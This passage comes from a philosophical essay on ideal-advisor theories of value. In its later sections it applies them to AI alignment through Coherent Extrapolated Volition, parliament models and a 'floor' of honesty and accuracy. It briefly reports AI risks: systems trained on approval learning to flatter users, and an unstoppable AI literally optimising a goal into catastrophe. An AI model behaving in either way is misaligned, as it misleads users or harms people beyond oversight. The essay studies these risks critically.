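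Lewis therefore relies more heavily on imagination than Railton does, and he asks what "we" would value rather than what one person would want for herself. He must then say who "we" are. If the word covers only people who are disposed to respond as the speaker does, two groups may have different values even if neither has imagined anything badly.

Michael Smith wanted to rule out this kind of relativism and to explain why moral judgments move people to act. In Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, he contrasts morality with etiquette. Someone may know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person, and not care. But Smith thinks that a person who judges an act right and has no inclination to do it is failing in some way by her own standards. Smith (2009) explains this failure by arguing that to judge something desirable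 is to believe that one would want it if one's state of mind were beyond any rational criticism. If Clara believes this about nursing but has no desire to nurse, her attitudes don't fit together.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith added that something is desirable only if all fully rational agents, actual and possible, would want it. Agreement among actual agents alone might be an accident. Everyone alive might want only pleasure, for example, while people in another possible world wanted something else. If he were right, the landlord's idealised self and the tenant's would want the same thing, and Smith's theory might yield something like impartiality without assuming it.

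He expected such agreement because rational people change their desires when argument changes their beliefs about what is desirable. He thought more people would come to reason well as religious influence declined and critical thinking improved.

Thirty years later, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calls this attempt a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, thinly disguised versions of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up thinking that morality depends on what people can justify to one another. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, we need to know whose premises are credible. Smith can't define credible premises as those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he was trying to use the agreement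 of ideal reasoners to establish that anything is desirable. In 1994 he had tried to exclude bad reasoners for group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now says he failed to define these faults without assuming which desires are correct.

Smith still believes in objective moral requirements, but he now tries to derive them from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good parasite, for instance, is good at getting nourishment at its host's expense. Agents form beliefs about how to satisfy their desires and act on them, and Smith thinks that an account of the best possible agent leads to moral requirements that apply to every agent capable of reflection. But as the parasite example shows, a kind's standard of success need not include any concern for others, so Smith has to show that the standard for agents does. At first sight, a landlord who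 was exceptionally good at getting what he wanted would meet that standard even if he had no concern for others.

### Could one person advise Clara?

These theories assume that an improved Clara could survey both lives and prefer one of them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the approach was unworkable. Fifteen years later, he defended informed desires against Enoch.

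One of his objections is that there would be too many voices. Clara's outlook will change as she gets older, so her fully informed self at nineteen may recommend the piano and her fully informed self at sixty may recommend the hospice. We need either a reason for listening to only one of them or a way to weigh their advice against each other. Assuming that they would all agree also requires an argument.

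Sobel also claims that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one can spoil a person's experience of another. *Against utilitarianism*, a blog post by the writer gwern, distinguishes two ways in which the advisor might gain this experience. She might live the lives one after the other, but a pianist who remembered forty years as a hospice nurse would not have the life that Clara is considering. Or she might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel finds the second model more plausible, but he objects that remembering a life from a very different point of view is not like living it. The advisor, who by then is neither a nurse nor a pianist, may misjudge both lives.

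He adds that the process might drive her mad. We could require her to remain sane, but perhaps nobody enough like Clara to advise her could stay sane through it.

Finally, the advisor might decide that Clara would be better off dead. Death is sometimes good for a person, but the advisor could reach this verdict for a bad reason. After so much knowledge and experience, she might see ordinary life as we would see living with severe brain damage ourselves, even if Clara would be perfectly happy in it. Sobel's explanation, quoted in Murphy (1999), is that full information removes limits that help give people their capacity to value things as they do.

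Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, attacks the same assumption. She describes the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which a single person could take in everything she would see and feel in each of her possible lives. Norlin (1995) reviews her argument and gives an example much like Clara's, a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike a choice between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves a person's tastes as they were, this choice determines which sensibilities she will have. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. Rosati thinks an advisor who could become both sorts would have no stable character of her own on which to base a preference between the two lives.

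Even if such an advisor could exist, Rosati doubts that Clara should listen to her. In Norlin's account, a person who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to feel their discomfort. Her advisor must have that empathy to understand the situation, so the advisor may want her to stop. But the person herself may not care, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want her to.

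### What defenders can say

Norlin replies that Rosati has shown the advisor to be puzzling, not impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to an advisor who knows everything about the options, not to one who knows everything that *Clara* is capable of knowing. Murphy likewise suggests that a theory that requires less information might avoid both Rosati's and Sobel's objections.

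This is probably the best reply, but it matters where we set the limit. Brandt restricted the facts to those available in the person's own time, and Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the science of the day. If nobody in 1900 knew that cigarettes cause cancer, smoking might have passed the test even for a smoker it killed. We avoid this result if we instead limit the facts to those Clara could take in, whether or not anyone has discovered them yet. Her advisor would then know about the cancer but would not need to have lived two whole lives.

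*Against utilitarianism* discusses a 2006 dissertation by Anton Tupa, who denies that the advisor has to experience a life to evaluate it. He thinks that factual knowledge is enough and that knowing what something is like adds nothing important to the evaluation. People sometimes give good advice about lives they have never led. A piano teacher who has never worked in a hospice may see that Clara would be happy there. But an advisor who judges from the facts alone still needs values to judge by. If she uses Clara's values at nineteen, she may undervalue things Clara would only learn to appreciate later.

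Defenders can also accept that there is sometimes no single best life. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for a person, and one reader of gwern's post suggests that two lives are incomparable if some well-informed advisors recommend one and some the other. This greatly weakens the objection about too many voices. The advisors might disagree about nursing and the piano but agree that Clara should not spend her life gambling. However, the theory may then offer no guidance on the choices that would change her most, which are the ones she most needs help with.

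Railton also replies to the worries about madness and despair by saying that the advisor is only an instrument for detecting the facts that make a life good for Clara, and all instruments can disturb what they measure. Even asking people what they prefer can change their preferences. He hopes that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs might eventually make the imaginary advisor unnecessary. We already know roughly how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned about the milk, and a long series of such small changes might lead to A+. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference to the result. Given Sobel's objection about lived experience, the order might matter, since Clara could respond differently to music after learning what hospice work is like.

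Railton's question also partly answers the objection about being better off dead. The advisor has to say what she would want if she were in Clara's position, with Clara's capacities, not how she would feel about losing her own. Railton concedes that she may be psychologically unable to set her own desires aside. If so, a defender would have to correct for her bias, which requires some idea of what unbiased advice would be.

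On authority, Railton observes that people often wonder whether they should want something because they suspect they know too little about it. If Clara became convinced that she would reject the piano after full reflection, she would probably count this against it. Norlin thinks that whether people would care in this way is a question for observation, not philosophical argument.

Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with her present motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997) replies that her ideals are part of what motivates her. If Clara already wishes she were more sympathetic, a sympathetic advisor represents something she cares about. The reply doesn't help if she has no such wish. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, extends Rosati's criticism by arguing that an advisor can reasonably want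 a person to want only what the advisor could justify to her.

The blog post objects to requiring that the advisor never make a mistake. Any procedure for judging lives will face some cases it can't decide, it argues, so an objection that relies on this requirement would count against nearly every moral theory. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson later answered Sobel along similar lines. This is a good defence of the advisor as a way of finding out what is good for Clara. It is weaker if the advisor's wishes are supposed to define what is good for her, because there would then be no separate fact about her good for the advice to get wrong.

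### The judge who must understand everyone

Some of these objections apply more strongly to Firth's observer, because he has to understand many people's lives. To judge a dispute between a nurse and a pianist, he must imagine both lives vividly, including what each can appreciate that the other can't. If Rosati is right that nobody could do this for two versions of Clara and keep a stable character, the observer is unlikely to manage it for thousands of strangers. The objection about too many voices also applies to him, since it raises the same problem as Brandt's complaint that ideal observers might disagree.

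Other objections affect the observer less, or differently. He doesn't have to resemble Clara, so Firth could give him whatever mental strength he needs to stay sane, although this may be hard to reconcile with the requirement that he be otherwise normal. Like Clara's advisor, he might look down on ordinary lives, but a benevolent observer like Campbell's would care how well those lives go, not how they compare with his own. His authority is harder to defend than the advisor's, because Clara knows that he is someone else, whereas she may only doubt that the advisor is really her.

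An account that requires less knowledge of its judge is easier to defend. Rawls's competent judge needs only ordinary knowledge and a sympathetic grasp of the interests in conflict, and many disputes can be settled without ranking whole lives. A housing officer can see that a night in a freezing car is worse for a tenant than a week's lost rent is for a landlord, without knowing which of them has the better life.

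Some decisions require harder comparisons. To decide impartially whether to fund a hospice or a music school, a council has to know how much each group stands to gain. Railton assumes that fully informed people would give fairly stable answers if they asked themselves whether something would matter more to them in one person's position or in another's. He thinks people make a weaker form of this comparison whenever they choose between futures in which they would have different desires. Rosati notes that Allan Gibbard defends a similar view, which he traces to Sidgwick, that comparing well-being is as much a problem within one life as between people. If so, replacing the judge with an improved self doesn't avoid the problem Harsanyi faced, because Clara still has to compare a nurse's satisfactions with a pianist's, even though both would be hers. Sobel thinks critics of utilitarianism have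 spent too much effort on how to add up the goodness of different lives, and too little on whether anyone can judge how good a single life is.

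## How do proposals to extrapolate human values use the conditions?

Philosophers invented the ideal advisor to explain what is good for a person. Some AI researchers think people may one day build an AI so capable that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals, and they have borrowed the philosophers' idea to work out which goals to give it.

### Why not give people what they ask for?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

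Fred will discover his mistake when he opens the box, but people can be wrong about their own wishes without ever finding out. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) describes an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the other photograph before asking him to explain his choice. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people work out their own desires much as they work out other people's, and often get them wrong. The experiment shows more directly that people can be wrong about their reasons, since a man who can't explain why he prefers a face may still prefer it. Even so, people's accounts of what they want would be poor instructions for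 a very powerful machine.

Programmers could give the AI a moral theory instead. Muehlhauser and Helm compare this to giving principles to an all-powerful genie that will enforce them literally and for ever. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that replay one delightful moment. A genie told to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy desires might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground.

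Yudkowsky argues that any short list of principles would leave out most of what people care about. Suppose the value of an outcome x were the sum of 245 separate human concerns:

U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + ... + U245(x).

An AI that knew only the first ten would sacrifice any of the other 235 for a small gain on those ten. For example, it might take away people's liberty to keep them safe. Yudkowsky doesn't think human psychology works by adding up a formula like this, but the point about omissions doesn't depend on that.

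He also worries that a fixed list would preserve the moral mistakes of the people who wrote it. When he wrote, many Americans could remember segregated buses. He suggests that later generations may be equally horrified by something that now seems harmless, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school.

An idealised target also appeals to programmers, as Yudkowsky explained in a comment on a post by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson. Telling a chess programmer that the computer should make "good moves" doesn't help. The programmer needs a definition of winning that a computer can work with, even if no computer could search every possible game. Similarly, an AI could model how a man makes decisions. If he is about to drink bleach because he thinks it is water, the AI could correct that belief in the model, run the model again and find that he would want something else.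 Full information then becomes a step in a calculation that programmers might hope to approximate.

### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should start by working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Extrapolating people's volition means predicting what they would want if they changed in certain ways. He lists the changes in short clauses, which he describes as poetic.

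| Clause | What the AI should do | Nearest of the four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | Correct factual mistakes, such as Fred's about the boxes | Full information |
| "Thought faster" | Allow for longer and cleverer thinking | Sound inference |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Take account of how people wish they could change | A sound mind |
| "Had grown up farther together" | Predict how people would develop in each other's company | None |
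| Wishes converge and cohere | Act where wishes agree and leave unsettled questions open | None |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Leave out desires that people would not want it to count | None |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Rewrite or replace the procedure if people would want that | None |

"Thought faster" is an imperfect match for sound inference. A housing officer who confuses two probabilities would still reach the wrong answer if he thought twice as fast. Yudkowsky therefore extends the phrase to include thinking more intelligently.

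He illustrates the third clause with a different story about Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but he has made this up to justify killing someone he hates. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI predicts that this hope would grow stronger, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it should not treat the murder as part of his volition.

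This resembles the requirement of a sound mind, because it removes the distorting effect of hatred, but here Fred's own ideals determine what counts as a distortion. The clause would have protected Petro Grigorenko from the psychiatrists who treated his political ideas as symptoms, as long as he had no wish to lose those ideas. It would not correct Wolf's JoJo, the dictator's son who approves of his own cruelty. Muehlhauser and Helm mention a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people, which is an easier case because he already wants to change.

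The fourth clause has no counterpart among the conditions. Yudkowsky includes it because people don't form their values in isolation, and because he hopes that living together makes them nicer. He allows the extrapolation to ignore some social influences, such as the most appealing trash television. Anyone who selects influences because they make people nicer assumes that niceness is an improvement. Muehlhauser and Helm, who are sympathetic to CEV, single out this clause as especially vulnerable.

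### Spread, muddle and distance

The AI also needs to judge how far to trust its predictions, and Yudkowsky suggests three measures, including spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can only assign a 30 per cent chance to someone wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. It would be medium if he needed a long education before the answer seemed obvious, and long if he could not understand the answer.

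Yudkowsky wants the AI to need much stronger grounds for making something happen than for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

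Yudkowsky calls the three measures ad hoc, and he partly withdraws the rules about influence later in the same paper. CEV is meant to be only a starting procedure for working out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a different kind of AI or a constitution. He came to think that strict rules about agreement could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, so he would keep them in the starting procedure only if they didn't have this effect. This makes the proposal easier to correct, but the caution about cheesecake might be dropped.

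### Where does impartiality come in?

None of the clauses requires anyone to be impartial, so a landlord who satisfied them all might still want to evict his tenant. Growing up farther together might make him kinder, but Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require kindness.

Yudkowsky applies impartiality to the choice of whose wishes the AI extrapolates. He wants it to consider all living people, and he says the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines an objector called Dennis, who thinks fairness means that Dennis should own the world. Yudkowsky answers that even a completely selfish person has reason to want the programmers to ignore such claims, unless he can get them to favor him instead of Dennis.

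This argument resembles Hare's, that nobody can make an exception for himself in a universal rule, but it appeals to self-interest instead of the meaning of moral words. It therefore works only on people who don't control the AI. If Dennis is the programmer, he can make the AI extrapolate his values alone. Yudkowsky has to rely on professional ethics to stop him, so the equal vote is a moral commitment the programmers already hold.

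Yudkowsky also says that, even if everyone has an equal vote, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but one possibility is to multiply the number of people by the strength and clarity of their preference. For example, 60 people with a preference of strength 2 and clarity 0.5 would have a total of 60, so they would lose to 10 people with a preference of strength 8 and clarity 1, whose total would be 80.

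Hare would also count strong preferences for more than weak ones, but Yudkowsky gives extra weight to wishes that rest on a "more settled philosophy". Suppose the tenant would suffer badly if she lost her home but sometimes thinks of moving nearer to her sister, while the landlord has a complete and consistent philosophy of property rights. Her wish could count for less than his even though she has more at stake. If impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, this method doesn't guarantee it.

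The method also gives no vote to animals or to people not yet born. Yudkowsky cares about both the people alive now and the far larger number who may live later, but later generations would influence the starting procedure only through the wishes of the living. Likewise, whether the AI freed caged chimpanzees would depend on what better-informed humans wanted for them.

### The case for extrapolated values

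Muehlhauser and Helm recommend the whole family of theories that includes CEV and the theories of Brandt, Railton and Lewis. They argue that extrapolation allows for moral progress, which a fixed list of values would prevent. It may also remove contradictions among a person's wishes, since people sometimes change a wish when they notice that it contradicts another.

Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that extrapolation may make human values simpler. Someone who could choose his own preferences might not keep a craving for ice cream that he owes to natural selection. But natural selection also helps explain why people love their children, so an accidental origin can't be enough reason to remove a value. Simpler values would be easier to program, but Muehlhauser and Helm warn that simple theories miss much of what people care about. Simplifying values is an improvement only if people would be content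 to lose what is left out.

Muehlhauser and Helm also hope that extrapolation would bring different people's values closer together. In their example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither Jesus nor Allah exists. The example assumes that atheists are right, which believers dispute. Even if atheists are right, Johnny and Abir have only lost a reason to disagree. Johnny might now devote himself to pleasure and Abir to duty. Muehlhauser and Helm claim only that values may converge to some degree. They list as open questions how far values would converge, whose values to extrapolate, and by what method.

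Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that neuroscience might help extrapolate a person's values. Some of the brain's valuations come from habit, which repeats whatever worked before, and others come from a system that plans towards goals. If the planning system is more consistent, researchers might be able to read a person's values from it and disregard the effects of habit. But consistency alone would not justify relying on the planning system, because a man who ignores pain on Tuesdays could be a very consistent planner. Muehlhauser and Helm prefer this system because they think people would endorse it on reflection, so they still need an account of ideal reflection before neuroscience can help.

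### A parliament of possible selves

Sobel argued that no single advisor could survey all the lives open to a person. Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that this matters less if extrapolation is used to find out what is valuable to someone rather than to define it. A definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, while a method of finding out only has to be reasonably accurate.

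They illustrate this with a model based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. To advise Clara, who is choosing between nursing and the piano, an AI would simulate many future Claras who had developed in different ways and from different ages. Some of them would form a parliament, where they could vote and make deals. For instance, the pianists might accept a career in nursing if the nurses agreed to keep her evenings free for music.

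Muehlhauser and Williamson say that this avoids three of Sobel's four objections. Voting combines the many voices into one recommendation, and no Clara has to live several lives in turn, so Sobel's worries about memory and madness don't arise. They concede that the parliament might still look down on ordinary life and decide that the real Clara would be better off dead. They also point out that no member would have experienced every life, and that the AI might fill the seats with Claras whose lives had driven them insane. Very accurate simulations, they add, might deserve moral concern.

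Allocating the seats is a further problem. If each simulated Clara gets one seat, and nine out of ten become nurses because nursing courses are easier to get into, the nurses will win every vote. The AI could instead give each kind of life the same number of seats, but it would then need a way to decide which lives are of the same kind. Neither arrangement is obviously connected to which life would be better for Clara.

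The parliament can find out what is good for Clara only if there is a fact about what is good for her. Enoch's comparison with a watch supports Muehlhauser and Williamson up to a point, because a slightly inaccurate watch is still useful. But people can check a watch against other clocks, and they would have no independent record of what is good for Clara to check the parliament against. Muehlhauser and Williamson say that they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew what their parliaments had decided. That seems reasonable, and it is enough to make the parliament worth consulting, but it doesn't show that the parliament is accurate enough for an AI to act on its verdict without asking Clara.

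### Aiming at what is right

Bostrom also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. He reasoned, in a 2014 book quoted by Delacroix (2018) in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, that humans understand right and wrong imperfectly and a superintelligence could understand them better. If the AI concluded that there were probably no suitable moral truths independent of people's points of view, it could fall back on CEV or shut itself down.

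This option treats human wishes as, at most, evidence of what is right. If everyone's extrapolated self agreed that the suffering of pigs did not matter, CEV would give the AI no reason to protect pigs. An AI that aimed at what is right would still protect them if their suffering did matter. The danger of this option is that the AI might discover that morality requires something people would hate even after full reflection.

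Under this option, the AI must also work out how to recognise rightness from non-moral facts alone, a problem that troubled defenders of the evidential reading. If the programmers help by defining "right" as whatever every ideal observer would approve of, the AI will have to deal with the disagreement between Firth and Brandt.

Delacroix objects to both CEV and Bostrom's alternative. She thinks the work of ethics is never finished, and that when people try to work out how to live, they also renew the practices that guide other people's judgment. If a machine told them how to live, they might lose the ability to ask the question, as muscles waste away without exercise. A defender of CEV can reply that people might want to keep making their own moral decisions, in which case the AI should let them. Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that set a few rules everyone could understand and did not manage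 the details of people's lives. Delacroix's comparison with muscles is a prediction about human psychology, and she gives little direct evidence for it. It is still a good reason not to assume that people lose nothing if they are given correct moral answers and stop looking for them.

### Who chooses the procedure?

An AI can't extrapolate a person's wishes without deciding how that person should acquire new knowledge. Suppose Fred is going to read every book in a library. He becomes a hermit who finds ambition childish if he starts with the mystics, but an adventurer who thinks hermits are cowards if he starts with the explorers. Both versions of Fred have read the same books and neither has made a factual mistake, so full information doesn't determine which version's wishes the AI should use.

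The programmers could choose the reading order themselves, but they would then be shaping Fred's values by their own. They could let the present Fred choose, but he may have no opinion, or insist on reading only what the elders of his village approve, which would defeat the purpose of informing him. They could also leave the choice to an improved Fred, but the hermit will probably put the mystics first and the adventurer the explorers. Nor would Fred's approval show that the order was right, since a successful brainwashing can also leave its victim grateful. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" is therefore circular unless there is some other way to decide which version of Fred to ask.

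Yudkowsky recognises that several reasonable starting procedures might lead to different stable results. He suggests that a CEV could compare them to see whether one is obviously best. But any comparison needs a standard, and the hermit and the adventurer would use different ones.

A defender of extrapolation can accept some of this indeterminacy, just as people use the word "bald" successfully without agreeing on how many hairs a bald man may have. Hardly any version of Fred would want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, whatever he read first, so the AI can safely rule that out. Where versions of Fred disagree, it can leave the choice open. This is a good reply if the AI's main job is to prevent disasters, but it is less helpful if extrapolation is meant to settle the moral questions on which people are most divided.

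Extrapolation faces another difficulty even if all the extrapolated versions of Fred agree. Suppose Fred has reached the end of the process, knows everything relevant and asks himself whether to become a hermit. He can't find the answer by asking what a fully informed Fred would choose, because he is that Fred, so he has to make up his mind. If values depend partly on such decisions, a person who treats his extrapolated self as an authority is waiting for someone else to make a decision he could make himself.

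Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He writes that people can't find an answer by consulting their volitions if they know no other way to answer, and expects humanity will have to settle many questions by deciding them. CEV would try to predict those decisions and leave room for the ones it could not predict. But even if it correctly predicts that Fred would choose to become a hermit, Fred has not made that choice. If it matters that people make such choices themselves, the AI has a reason to leave the choices to them even when it is confident of the result.

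### Is there a shared core to extrapolate?

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the search for a common human goal. They think CEV implies that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's better selves would reject. Following the political theorist Michael Walzer, they deny that each culture has added its own details to a moral core that everyone shares. People feel a breach of a purely local rule as strongly as a breach of one that philosophers consider universal, and usually can't tell the two kinds of rule apart.

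On their view, societies survive because laws, courts, legislatures and informal norms let people live together despite deep disagreement. AI developers should therefore help keep conflicts under control and make sure that those who lose a decision still have reason to take part in society, instead of looking for values that would please everyone.

The criticism is partly unfair to Yudkowsky. He thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single moral theory for everyone to discover, and he wants the AI to stop if people's wishes don't fit together. Leibo and colleagues retell a story of his in which religious fundamentalists are about to finish a superintelligent AI and imagine that an atheist had finished one first. Both sides conclude that neither should impose its morality on the other. Leibo and colleagues treat this as the discovery of a shared volition, but the two sides still disagree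 about God. They have agreed only on how to deal with that disagreement, which is the kind of settlement Leibo and colleagues themselves recommend.

They are right that CEV would have little to do if few wishes cohered. They argue that even the aim of preventing AI from killing everyone is controversial, because people disagree about how much money and effort to spend on it now. But that is a disagreement about priorities, and someone who would rather spend the money on hospitals can still care about human extinction. An agreement that covers only a few disasters could still be worth having.

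Their own proposal needs a standard for judging institutions. They acknowledge that many people in the past considered slavery appropriate, so a society can have effective norms and still be terribly unjust. They hope for "collective flourishing", but someone has to decide whose flourishing counts.

Leibo and colleagues also raise a problem for the condition of sound inference. They say that there is no universally accepted way of reasoning, and that many communities refuse to act on long chains of hypothetical steps because wishful thinking can go unnoticed in them. An AI that predicted what people would believe if they "thought faster" would have to decide whose standards of argument to extend. The housing officer's error about the noise complaint is an error in any culture, but it is much less clear how far a reasonable person should rely on a ten-step argument about the distant future.

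### A fixed floor

Developers now train many AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that this repeats the mistake of giving Fred box A when he wants the diamond in box B. People say they want accurate answers, but in the moment they tend to reward agreement more than correction, so a system trained for approval learns to flatter them.

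Kazeev and Phan also oppose pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI reflect the full variety of human values. They argue that some widely held values do great harm. For example, where bribery is normal, an assistant that adapted to local values would help people arrange bribes.

One proposal is to set a minimum standard, or "floor", that no user's or community's values could override. Under this proposal, the AI would aim at competence, meaning solving the user's real problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. People's values could shape its behaviour in any way within those limits.

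Like Yudkowsky, Kazeev and Phan prefer what people would want on reflection to what they reward in practice. But they object that CEV still makes human wanting the final test of what is correct. If idealised humanity approved of some well-meant lies, an AI that followed CEV would tell those lies, whereas Kazeev and Phan's floor would forbid them. They add that "knew more" and "thought faster" already imply accuracy and competence, and that researchers can test a system for both today. This makes full information and sound inference requirements on the machine itself rather than on imaginary people.

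The floor includes no requirement like impartiality. An accurate, honest and law-abiding assistant could still help a landlord carry out a lawful but heartless eviction. Kazeev and Phan leave trade-offs between legitimate values to the people involved, so they would need to say whether the eviction involves such a trade-off.

Kazeev and Phan defend the floor by arguing that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. This argument works well for accuracy but less well for honesty. They acknowledge that flattering illusions can keep people motivated, and that exaggerated confidence in a treatment can help patients stick to it. If honesty mattered only because it was useful, the AI should lie in such cases. They forbid this, which is a defensible moral position but doesn't follow from the usefulness of honesty.

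The rule of law raises a similar question. Kazeev and Phan define it by how predictably and impersonally a state applies its rules, so a state can meet the definition while applying unjust rules. They treat unjust laws as a separate problem. They also grant that any defence of the floor comes from within a particular tradition, but reply that each part of the floor has an external measure, whereas values such as views on gender roles do not. We can measure whether an AI is honest, but that doesn't show that honesty should take priority over kindness when the two conflict.

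Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), whom Kazeev and Phan discuss, propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate the standards it must follow. Kazeev and Phan fear that negotiators with harmful values would get those values into the agreement, so they want the floor set before negotiations begin. But they also want developers to publish the floor with their reasons and let affected communities challenge it, which brings back some of the negotiation they distrust.

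## How would the conditions choose between conflicting values?

The four conditions can work as a filter, like Kazeev and Phan's floor, which rules out some values and leaves people to argue over the rest. For each value that someone brings to a dispute, we ask whether he would still hold it if he met all four conditions. If he would not, we rule it out.

### What the filter removes

People would give up some attitudes if they knew the correct facts. Kazeev and Phan report that people in rich countries typically underestimate how many of the world's children receive vaccines. A voter might want her government to stop paying for vaccines abroad because she thinks they reach hardly anyone. If she learned the correct figures, she would have to give up that reason, but she might still think that a government should help its own citizens first, and the figures have no bearing on that view.

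Others depend on bad inference. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had told the court that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring the chance of one such death, about one in 8,500, which is valid only if the two deaths are independent. Brothers may share a genetic weakness. Even a correct figure would not have been the chance that she was innocent, because mothers who murder two babies are also extremely rare. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed some test results. Anyone who had condemned her because of the figure should have stopped condemning her, but had no reason to stop believing that killing a child is wrong.

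Giving equal weight to everyone's interests rules out a different kind of value. In the early twentieth century, some American cities had laws against black families moving into white neighbourhoods. Chang (2000) notes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1917. A supporter of these laws could have been calm, logical and well informed, but supporting them required treating a black buyer's interest in a decent house as less important than a white buyer's equal interest.

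People who calm down drop some of the demands they made in a panic. When bubonic plague broke out in Zaire and India in the 1990s, the authorities imposed military quarantines. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, point out that the authorities did not do the same for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which cause more illness and death. The comparison is imperfect, since malaria is spread by mosquitoes, which a quarantine does not stop. But if people stop demanding a military quarantine when news coverage declines, even though the danger is the same, fear probably caused the demand.

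In the vaccine, Sally Clark and plague cases, someone reached a judgment by combining a more basic value with a mistake. The filter removes the judgment but leaves the basic value. Only the requirement to give people equal weight removes a basic value, the belief that white people matter more. It can do this because impartiality is itself a moral commitment, as Gewirth's objection to Hare suggested.

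Many conflicting values satisfy the conditions. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi repeats a story about Freud, who refused strong painkillers while dying of a very painful illness. "I prefer to think in torment than not to be able to think clearly," he said. Most patients would probably choose relief. Harsanyi accepts either choice if the patient has considered the facts carefully. A hospital can let each patient decide, but a group that has to adopt one policy for everybody can't avoid the conflict this way.

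### A clinic or a valley unit

Suppose a health board has enough money for one of two projects. A clinic in the town would give 20 people 3 more healthy years each, or 60 years in all. A unit in a nearby valley would give each of its patients 2 more healthy years.

One board member relies on an old census, which implies that the valley has 10 patients, so he expects the unit to produce only 20 years. There are actually 50 patients, who would gain 100 years. Another member knows that a screening programme flagged 80 people in the valley, but she ignores the 30 false alarms and counts 160 years. A third counts every townsperson double. A fourth is so enraged with the valley's residents for blocking a new road that he counts their years as nothing.

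| Board member | Town clinic | Valley unit | Choice | Failed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the old census | 60 | 20 | Town | Full information |
| Ignores the false alarms | 60 | 160 | Valley | Sound inference |
| Counts townspeople double | 120 | 100 | Town | Impartiality |
| Is enraged with the valley | 60 | 0 | Town | Sound mind |
| Counts every year equally | 60 | 100 | Valley | None |
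| Doubles gains to the worse-off | 120 | 100 | Town | None |

The member who ignores the false alarms makes the same choice as the one who counts correctly, but her judgment is not justified. If a third project had offered 120 years, her mistake would have led her to reject it.

The member in the last row has the right numbers, reasons well, is calm and has no ties to the town. She thinks a healthy year matters twice as much if it goes to someone who is badly off. The town patients have been ill since childhood, while the valley patients fell ill only in old age. She therefore doubles the town's 60 years and gets 120 against the valley's 100, as the member who favours townspeople does.

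A role swap can distinguish her principle from his bias. Suppose the valley patients were the ones who had been ill since childhood. She would now double the valley's years, get 200 for the valley against 60 for the town, and choose the valley. He would still double the town's years, get 120 against 100, and choose the town. He might guess the purpose of the test and lie, so the board would do better to give him old files with the place names changed.

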